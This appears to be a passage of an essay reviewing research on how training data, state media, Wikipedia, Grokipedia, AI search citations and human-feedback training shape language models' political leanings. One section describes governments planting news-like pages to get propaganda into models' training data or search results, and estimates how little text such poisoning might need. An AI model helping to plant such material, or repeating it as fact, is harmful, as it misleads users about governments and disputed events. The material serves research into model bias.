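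In a 2024 experiment, Kai Chen and colleagues trained models on slanted examples of instructions and answers instead of news. Small amounts were enough to shift a model's positions, and the shift spread to topics that the examples didn't cover. Training on such examples is a form of post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that small amounts of web text would do the same.

Kamal and colleagues found that nonpolitical text can also shift Political Compass scores. A convincing experiment of this kind would therefore compare partisan text with a control, nonpolitical text in the same language and of similar length.

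### Chinese government text in the training data

The strongest evidence of this kind comes from *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies, five of them about China, on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

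They first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training collection built from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million Chinese documents. They represented each document as a list of counts, a and b for a given pair, of every five-word sequence it contained, and calculated

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when they have the same sequences in the same proportions. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. A web page that copies a document can still score low, because web pages often include menus, advertisements and other articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

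About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24.0 percent. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so removing official websites from the training data would leave most of this text in place.

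*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues' summary of their work for a general audience in Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia in such a collection. This figure compares documents that share text with state media against pages on Wikipedia's own site, so it leaves out copies of Wikipedia elsewhere. When the researchers made a fairer comparison by searching for text copied from both sources, the ratio was 12, which is still large.

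Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished the state text from the rest of CulturaX, gave models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the completion was close to the real ending. Five GPT and Claude models succeeded with 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as with common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were also less predictable by a standard statistical measure, so the models probably weren't guessing well.

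This is good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data, but not that they came from state media. A foreign newspaper that quoted a Party slogan to criticize it would also help a model memorize the slogan.

### Adding the text to a model

To find out what such text does to a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents:

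- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics and dates;
- a random sample of Chinese web pages that excluded both kinds of article.

Each version then received the same training in English to answer questions. The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 model trained without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, a version's answers should have been more favorable about half the time. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favorable answer almost 80 percent of the time.

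The random web pages also made the answers more favorable, but by a smaller amount. Part of the shift therefore comes from training on any Chinese text. That part might reflect ordinary patriotism, indirect government influence or just the additional training. The scripted articles had a larger effect than ordinary news from the same controlled press, which suggests that the scripts themselves contributed to the shift.

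For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on random web pages answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The one trained on scripted articles also answered no, and added that "China is a democratic country".

That last answer shows that the model learned to apply the word "democracy" to China, as the Chinese government does, without rejecting democracy. A survey question about whether democracy is good could miss this change, but one about whether China's citizens can vote out their government might detect it.

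The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of state media on a commercial model. Llama was trained on the Chinese articles just before it was trained to answer questions, and recent text influences a model more than earlier text. The researchers also adjusted a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, to save computing power. They describe the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely their method resembles commercial training. A repeat with the newer Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

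The "almost 80 percent" figure also measures how often answers changed in one direction, not by how much. A slightly more favorable sentence about a Party congress counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy.

### The same question in two languages

In the Llama experiment, the effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

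Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

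That comparison helps to explain the Mandarin results on leaders, where models rated both democratic and authoritarian leaders more highly. If prompting in Chinese made models more positive about everything, their answers about other countries should also have become more favorable. In a larger test judged by a language model, answers about Britain and the United States did not clearly change, but several models were more favorable toward Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This is hard to explain by patriotism alone and easier to explain by text from the Chinese government, which is on good terms with both countries.

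In both companies' pairs of models, the larger, more capable model showed a bigger difference than the smaller one. Claude Opus gave the more favorable answer in Chinese 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, and GPT-4o did so 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5.

The researchers then replaced their own questions with real ones about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT users and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favorable in Chinese. People may also encounter a model's opinions in text they ask it to write. In a sample of political requests made to ChatGPT in Chinese, half asked it to write something, such as a school essay, and only 30 percent asked for information or an opinion.

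### Beyond China

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in other countries. They selected 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live, so that most text in the language comes from a single media system. These include Vietnam and Turkmenistan as well as Denmark and Poland. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

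The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favorable of the two. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages were about equally favorable, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and a correlation can't rule out all of those differences as explanations. For example, a model might give blander answers in languages it knows poorly, such as Turkmen, and a bland answer about a dictator will look favorable. If so, its answers about foreign governments should be blander too. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which counts against this explanation. The original pattern also mostly held when they compared answers with those in Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

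All of these models are now old, so the researchers repeated the work in 2026 with nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports the results. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer tended to be the more favorable one (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models also completed memorized phrases more often than the old ones. Developers' improvements to their models since 2024 have not removed the pattern.

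A correlation of −0.89 shows that the countries fall into a very regular order, but the differences between answers could still be small. Unlike the original, the repeat excluded questions that a model had refused to answer. This hardly affects GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 percent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent, and how it would have answered those is unknown.

Waight and colleagues note that their collections capture only part of what governments do to the media, and almost none of the indirect effects, so the true share of state-influenced text is probably higher than 1.64 percent. The scripted articles in the Llama experiment are also more tightly controlled than most such text, and nobody can compare a commercial model with an identical one trained without state media. Waight and colleagues argue that state influence best explains all six results together, though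 each has other possible explanations. That seems right for China, where the evidence traces the influence from the training text to the models' answers. For the other countries, it is a reasonable inference from a correlation.

### A lean that changes with the language

The values expressed in internet text vary by language, so a model trained on it may lean differently in different languages. Questions about Vietnam's government tend to get more favorable answers in Vietnamese than in English. The overrepresentation argument treats the web as a single Western influence, which is a fair approximation for English but a poor one for Vietnamese.

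English text isn't uniformly Western either. Li and colleagues found 8.3 million English pages from Russian state media and 6.4 million from British public broadcasters. In their case-study sample, Russia's controlled outlets had published 215,984 articles in English, compared with 4,066 from Ukraine's. These pages are a tiny part of all English text, but a larger part of the text on subjects such as Crimea, which the Russian articles describe as having "rejoined" Russia.

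A difference between languages also doesn't show which answer is skewed. If GPT-3.5 describes the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English, the English answer could still be the skewed one, because English-language text about China has its own slant. Judging which answer is closer to the truth requires checking both against facts, such as whether independent candidates can run for China's presidency.

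The effect seems to be more on opinions of particular governments than on principles. The models Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik tested gave nearly perfect marks to elections, courts and a free press in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, among other languages. Years of state media in those languages evidently didn't lead the models to reject these institutions, perhaps because governments rarely argue openly against them and more often claim to have them already.

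The experiments provide causal evidence that a model's answers follow its training text, but mostly for text that praises an authoritarian government. None of them removed Western news from a model's training data and measured whether its support for free elections fell. Text can probably move models toward liberal-democratic values too, but the claim that Western text does so still rests partly on analogy.

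### Planting text for models to learn

If ordinary propaganda can influence models by accident, governments might try to do it on purpose. The *Nature* researchers say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have done so deliberately, but they expect future attempts. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, who is more worried. She describes state-backed outlets that imitate real news organizations, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. The two views are compatible because Waight and colleagues studied scripts written for Chinese newspaper readers, while Sadeghi is describing sites that may be intended for crawlers.

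The Llama result suggests that planting could work with a modest amount of text, since 6,400 articles is about what a large newspaper publishes in a few months. But someone who plants pages on the web can't make a developer train a model on them last, or stop the developer from filtering them out. Planted pages in Chinese would also be diluted by other text, since CulturaX alone contains almost 190 million Chinese documents.

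Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a great deal of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. By that reasoning, models would be much easier to influence in Turkmen than in English. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies, not only propaganda offices, influence models in this way. That influence is presumably beneficial if the schedules are correct.

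Planted pages can also reach a chatbot through web search, without being in its training data. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in the languages of the countries that claim them. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered with and without articles from state media. When a model was given articles from one country's state media, its answers moved toward that country's claim. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English, the language governments use to address foreigners. Newer models may be better at recognizing a partisan source.

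Accuracy here meant agreement with Wikipedia. State media made the models less accurate in 8 of 16 settings and more accurate in 2. Wikipedia improved accuracy in 7 of 8, which is less surprising given that it was also the standard. When a model read articles from all the claimants together, its answers became more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia least of all. Consulting sources from every government involved may therefore make a chatbot's answers more consistent without making them better.

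## What authoritative sources contribute

Authoritative sources differ from forums and blogs in that an institution checks what they publish. A journal sends manuscripts to reviewers, a newspaper editor asks for a second source, and a statistics office publishes its methods so that outsiders can find mistakes. The amount of checking varies even within one source. For example, a newspaper may carefully check its war reporting but not its horoscopes.

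A source's authority depends on how well its claims are checked, not on its popularity or official status. Millions of people can share a rumor that nobody has checked. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on vaccines and autism to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, although large studies in several countries had found no link. The page was still official, but there was less reason to trust it. Authoritative sources can also be wrong because reviewers miss errors, and a blogger who checks nothing is sometimes right.

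Developers can give authoritative sources extra weight when they mix training data, filter web pages, or build a chatbot that searches the web.

### Weights in the training mixture

Most companies now keep their training mixtures secret, but OpenAI published GPT-3's in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The third column below is derived from the second, and the others are OpenAI's figures.

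| Source | Tokens | Share of all tokens | Share of training | Times the model saw each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Wikipedia made up 0.6 percent of the tokens in the dataset but 3 percent of the tokens used in training. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so Wikipedia's share was about 9 billion, or roughly three passes through its text. Most of Common Crawl's text was never used. On average, a Wikipedia sentence appeared in the model's training about eight times as often as a Common Crawl sentence.

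WebText2 had a much larger share of the training, and OpenAI chose its pages by popularity. The original WebText contained pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined a public replica and found that its most common sites were the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. So popularity among Reddit users led mostly to authoritative sources, but with a liberal tilt. In 2016, 43 percent of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19 percent conservative. The ten most common sites also included the *Daily Mail*, which Wikipedia's editors have largely barred as a source since 2017.

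Other developers made similar choices. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's Gopher drew about 10 percent of its training data from news and 2 percent from Wikipedia. *Dolma* (2024) describes repeating "knowledge-intensive documents", such as scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, as common practice. Developers do this to make models better informed, but it also gives the models more exposure to the politics of those texts.

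### Filters that recognize a style

The weights cover only sources a developer picks by name. For the rest of the web, developers use quality filters, programs that score each page and discard those with low scores. GPT-3's filter was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and WebText pages from random web pages, so it gave higher scores to pages that resembled the chosen sources. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that Google used almost the same examples to train the filter for its PaLM model.

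Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, a school in a fully urban county scored about 7 percentage points above one in a fully rural county, and a school in an area where the share of adults with college degrees was 17 percentage points higher scored about 1 point higher. These effects are modest, and all the measured factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above pieces about food, and articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

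The filter also did not distinguish reliable from unreliable news. When Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated high or low on factual accuracy, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. A filter of this kind favors prose that sounds fact-checked. It would probably accept a ministry's press release written like a wire report, and it might reject an accurate first-person account of a rigged election.

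Newer filters favor good explanations more and resemblance to an encyclopedia less. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes two. One was trained on examples of instructions and answers and on highly rated posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other was trained partly on pages that a language model had rated educational. A clear account of how courts restrain governments should score well on both, but so should a clear chapter from an authoritarian state's civics textbook.

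These filters may do less to select good text than their name suggests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that they help mainly by removing junk, and that the remaining text doesn't closely resemble the examples of good text. One filter had learned to score short texts higher. If a developer's filter mostly removes spam, it gives little extra weight to any political view.

### Which sources chatbots cite

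When a chatbot searches the web, the sources it links to are often foreign. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, put questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries to three search engines and four language models. When users searched from the country concerned and in its own language, only 41.3 percent of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The language models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Most of the gap between local users and local news therefore predates AI search, which widened it. The models were fairly old and included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

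The language of a question affects which sources AI systems use. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) finds that Google's AI summaries often prefer American and international health institutions to a country's own. Asking in the national language instead of English raised the share of local sources 3.5-fold in Japan and 13.5-fold in South Korea. A Korean parent who asks about vaccines in English is therefore more likely to get an American agency's page, regardless of the page's quality. But *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) finds that chatbots lean on English-language sources even for news in other languages.

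Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed 366,087 citations from real conversations, of which 9 percent were to news outlets. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5 percent of OpenAI's news citations, 23.6 percent of Perplexity's and 26.3 percent of Google's. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3 and 1.2 percent. OpenAI's models drew more than a third of their news citations from two wire services, Reuters and the Associated Press, both of which count as centrist.

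Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, but the study counts an outlet as left-leaning if registered Democrats on Twitter shared its links much more than registered Republicans did. By that standard, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC are left-leaning, though neither operates under a free press. Both were among Perplexity's most cited sources. The study is decent evidence that American conservatives' preferred outlets are nearly absent, but poor evidence about liberal-democratic values. Similarly, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports that in a search for sources on the 2026 midterms, chatbots had cited too few right-leaning articles to make up a balanced set for three of the questions.

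In Britain, contracts and technical blocks explain part of the pattern. *Revealed* (2026), a report from the left-of-center think tank IPPR, tested four AI tools on 100 news queries. ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58 percent of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4 percent and the BBC in none. The *Guardian* has a licensing deal with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to keep AI companies away from its content. But Google's Gemini also used the *Guardian* more than any other source, in 53 percent of answers, so the OpenAI deal can't fully explain the newspaper's prominence.

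The lean can also go the other way, as it did in Iceland. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) matched 153 citations with a national survey of news audiences and found that 57 percent went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most used news source, received none. A simple preference in AI search for authority or for the left would not easily explain RÚV's absence. Which pages a crawler can reach may matter more.

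A skewed list of sources doesn't always produce a skewed answer. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) finds that similar answers can rest on different sources. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined AI summaries of politically neutral articles. When the article came from a left-leaning outlet, 6 percent of the summaries leaned left and almost none leaned right. When it came from a right-leaning outlet, 9 percent leaned right and 1 percent leaned left. So an outlet's politics can affect a summary, but usually don't.

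### Wikipedia's rules and its slant

Wikipedia matters at all three points and is often the most cited site in AI search. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found it cited in 49 percent of answers from OpenAI's search model and 28 percent of Google's AI summaries.

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so Wikipedia relies on other editors and on rules about sources to check what is written. Its neutrality policy requires an article to represent the significant views published in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources, rather than their public support. An article that follows the policy will therefore share any lean its sources have. For example, if reliable sources divide 90 to 10 on whether a law weakened the courts, the article should give far more room to the larger side, even if voters are evenly split.

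Wikipedia editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have often debated. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) describes the list's categories, which run from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". The list has only 880 domains, and editors don't enforce it strictly. Domains rated generally reliable receive 12.7 percent of English Wikipedia's citations, generally unreliable ones 2.9 percent, and blacklisted ones 0.04 percent. Most citations go to sources that aren't on the list.

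Several studies have found that Wikipedia leans mildly to the left. In 2018, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics with their counterparts in *Encyclopædia Britannica*. The Wikipedia articles used more of the phrases that Democrats in Congress favor, but the slant was weaker in articles with more revisions. In 2024, David Rozado found that Wikipedia tended to associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-center ones.

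Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that Wikipedia's editors gradually interpreted the neutrality rule more firmly against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and that editors who disagreed left. The site became more reliable and, in American terms, seemed more liberal. Some of the apparent slant may therefore come from better fact-checking, though that would hardly explain a harsher tone toward conservative politicians in general.

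*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is the study that best separates left-right lean from liberal democracy. It had four language models rate English articles about 1,394 government members from around the world, from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favor), and compared the ratings with experts' scores for the politicians' parties. Wikipedia was slightly more favorable to politicians from parties more supportive of LGBT equality (by 0.077 points per standard deviation) and to those from parties more open to immigration. A party's commitment to free elections and democratic norms made no significant difference.

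Wikipedia's biographies seem to favor socially liberal politicians, not supporters of democracy in general. The nine party positions together explained only 6 percent of the variation in ratings. The ratings may also be unreliable, because the models that judged the biographies were trained on Wikipedia several times over and may have learned from it what neutral prose sounds like.

### Grokipedia

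Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025. Musk promised an encyclopedia free of Wikipedia's bias. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. At launch, 56 percent of them carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia.

The remaining articles differed more, especially in their sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5 percent of all Grokipedia articles cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.6 percent of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia's editors drew up the blacklist, and Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia company, but ratings from outside experts gave a similar result. Grokipedia also had more academic sites among its 100 most cited domains, with 19 to Wikipedia's two. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) credits Grokipedia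 with finding obscure material that Wikipedia lacks.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) scored the biographies of 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, using a program that estimates whether a sentence's writer supports conservatives or liberals, and compared the scores with the politicians' voting records. Politicians with more conservative voting records had biographies that scored as more conservative, and the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia (0.437) as on Wikipedia (0.210). Republicans whom Musk's political action committee had backed got no additional boost in their scores.

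Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum rather than favoring a party. Their own equation suggests that it does a little more. The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is

0.067 + 0.227 × (politician's score)

which is zero at a score of about −0.3, well inside Democratic territory. A politician at the exact center gets a more conservative-sounding biography. Vlahos and colleagues also found that Grokipedia treated economically right-wing politicians more warmly and supporters of LGBT equality more coldly. But it was warmer toward politicians from parties committed to democratic norms, too, by 0.119 points per standard deviation. An encyclopedia can evidently move right and still favor democrats.

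Grokipedia also shows how an encyclopedia can go out of date when checking stops. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found that the site had made no decisions on readers' corrections since April 24 and that more than 13,000 suggestions were waiting. SpaceX, another Musk company, went public on June 12, but in August Grokipedia's article on the company still didn't mention the listing. The site has since begun updating articles again, according to Monakhova's Russian article, *Grok Has Started Checking Articles in Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia Again*. By March, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, compared with some 25 million times for Wikipedia, so its influence on chatbots is still small.

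### Western values or better checking?

There is a good case that authoritative sources bring Western liberal values into language models. The leading journals and international newsrooms are mostly in North America and Western Europe, and scientists and wire services publish in English for readers worldwide. Their staff also differ politically from the general public. In a 2022 survey of American journalists by Lars Willnat, David Weaver and Cleveland Wilhoit, 36 percent were Democrats and 3 percent Republicans, with most of the rest independent. Surveys of American professors find far more liberals than conservatives. This evidence is mostly about left-right lean, but journalists and academics have a more direct reason to support liberal-democratic values, because they need free expression to do their jobs. A conservative newspaper and a socialist one will therefore both object when a government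 jails a reporter.

The opposing argument is that these sources make models more accurate. Journals retract papers, newspapers print corrections, and rivals benefit from exposing each other's mistakes. These checks work poorly where a government can punish critics. Open editing isn't enough by itself, either. Croatian Wikipedia had the same name and software as the English edition, but far-right nationalists controlled it for most of the 2010s because too few other editors were there to stop them.

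An official source can have less evidence behind it than its critics do, as in Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The national electoral council declared that Nicolás Maduro had won but never published results by polling station. The opposition published scanned tally sheets online from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, and they showed its candidate winning by about two to one. The Carter Center, an American organization that had observed the election, said it could not verify the official result. A chatbot that relies on foreign newspapers will side with the opposition. Western bias against Maduro could explain this, but so could the evidence, since anyone can check the tally sheets and the council published nothing that would let people check its total.

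The accuracy case is harder to make for Bolivia's 2019 election. The country's electoral tribunal declared that Evo Morales had won in the first round. The Organization of American States, based in Washington, said that a late change in the vote count was hard to explain, and news outlets around the world repeated the claim. Morales resigned within three weeks. Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez later showed that the late change could be explained without fraud. The organization had also reported other irregularities, which their analysis didn't settle.

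In Bolivia, well-regarded sources spread a weak claim against a left-wing government that Washington disliked, and other researchers publicly corrected it. But what a language model learns depends on the amount of text as well as its quality, and a burst of headlines usually outweighs a journal article that appears years later. Corrections therefore improve the public record faster than they improve the training data. I expect authoritative sources to make models more accurate but also to give them a more Western point of view, especially on breaking news and foreign politics.

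### Do free institutions produce better-checked sources?

Two of Dahl's institutions, free criticism of the government and independent sources of information, are also needed to check what the government says. If countries that have them produce more reliable text, a developer who selects for reliability will collect text from liberal democracies without trying to.

Official economic statistics can be checked against satellite measurements of night-time light, which governments can't alter. In 2022, Luis Martínez compared growth in night-time light with official economic growth. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and he estimated that they overstate their annual growth by about 35 percent. An economy's actual growth rate is politically neutral, but the chance that a statistics office will publish it honestly seems to depend on the political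 system.

The link between political freedom and reliable sources is weaker on subjects where rulers have no stake in the answer. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, while Soviet biologists had to endorse Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity because Stalin supported it. China today produces much excellent physics and chemistry, so a developer could reasonably trust a Chinese chemistry journal and distrust a Chinese newspaper's account of a protest. Free countries also publish badly checked claims, as the CDC's page on autism shows, but other scientists there can publicly dispute them.

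Reliable text from democracies conveys values as well as facts. A newspaper that reports an election count accurately may also run an editorial on why elections matter, and a model learns from both. Dropping the opinion pages would remove the explicit arguments for press freedom but keep the reports of jailed journalists. Whether those reports are themselves ideological is a separate question.

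## What human feedback and written principles contribute

The fourth premise of the overrepresentation argument is that post-training does not undo the lean a model gets from its pretraining text. Ceron and colleagues' results for OLMo 3 support this, but one model is limited evidence, and post-training could magnify a small lean or create a new one.

### How ratings change a model's answers

Post-training usually starts with example dialogues for the model to imitate. Ratings come next. The classic way of using them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

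1. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) matches the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B.
3. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

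Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that the third step approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the weight on earning a high score rather than staying close to the original model. Suppose the original model is equally likely to answer the free-press question with a plain yes or a survey of views, and 60 percent of raters prefer the plain yes. The two scores will differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the assistant will say yes 60 percent of the time, matching the raters' preference. If β is 5, the odds become 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1, and it will say yes 88 percent of the time. This is one way that sharpening can arise. The result also depends on the original model. If that model already favored the plain yes by 3 to 1, the assistant would say yes 96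 percent of the time with β at 5.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, but they aim at the same result.

Politics can enter this process in several places. Raters have political views, and the company's instructions tell them what counts as a better answer. People also choose the requests and write the example dialogues. A company can replace many of the raters with a language model that picks whichever answer better fits a written principle.

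The reward model can also introduce views, because developers build it from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships. One developer had used the same ratings to train a version on each, yet the Llama version's top answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was "Love". The base models already differed in this way. Training on about 100,000 rated pairs mostly removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. These results show that pretraining can influence the scores that developers use to correct its effects, but they are not evidence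 that Llama is more liberal-democratic, because "Freedom" could mean personal independence as easily as civil liberties.

### The trouble with questioning a base model

Researchers can find out what post-training adds by giving the same test to a base model and to the assistant made from it, but a base model continues text, so it may not answer the questions.

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) also gave five base models the tests that had placed most chatbots left of center. The base models scored close to the center, which may suggest that post-training creates the lean, but Rozado calls the result inconclusive. Random answers also landed near the center, so the base models may have been neutral or may just have produced noise. Their responses were unusable 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the chatbots. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed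 with the automatic scoring of the base models only 56 percent of the time.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama and OLMo base models gave no yes-or-no answers when asked directly. Adding examples of answered questions to the prompt let the researchers compare these base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the lean on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

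Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used mock interviews instead. They gave three base models an interview transcript that broke off where the participant should reply, and told the post-trained versions to play a participant. Another model then sorted the replies into the answer options of 59 Pew questions about the economy. Between 25 and 27 percent of the base models' answers would have had to change to match the American public's, compared with 37 to 46 percent of the post-trained models'.

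The base models' advantage is less impressive than it looks, because spreading answers evenly over the options would have scored 27 percent. The base models did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. When asked to estimate how Americans had answered, the post-trained versions were usually more accurate. Although post-training makes a model's own answers more uniform, the model evidently keeps its information about how divided people are.

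### Before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). It put 1,498 Pew questions to nine models and measured how closely each model's spread of answers matched those of 60 groups of Americans, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows OpenAI's base model davinci and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback.

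| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, and the later model's were closest to those of liberals and people on high incomes. But the later model was further from every group in the table than the base model was, including liberals. Much of this is due to sharpening, as the later model often gave a single option a probability above 99 percent. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was more than 99 percent, which is higher than among Democrats.

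The raters are an obvious possible cause of the change. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI described an earlier group of raters as mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated its commercial models. It also built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so different pretraining could account for some of the change. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs still resembled the base models.

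*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared base models and chatbots on partisan language, policy recommendations and tone. On all three, base models leaned mildly left and chatbots further left. This suggests that post-training amplifies an existing lean, although incoherent text from the base models could also have made their lean look smaller than it was.

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, July 2025) attributes what it calls a "liberal tilt" to four causes: training text from educated Western writers, human feedback, the dominance of liberal theories in academic ethics, and safety training that steers models away from controversy. All four are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately. Part of their evidence is what chatbots told them about their own training, and a chatbot has no record of which stage produced an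 opinion.

Across twelve scales, the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was more liberal than the base version by an average of 11 percent of a scale's range. Its scores were more liberal on seven scales, more conservative on four and unchanged on one. Most of the average comes from a single scale on sexism, where the shift was 95 percent of the range. Without that scale, the average falls to about 3 percent.

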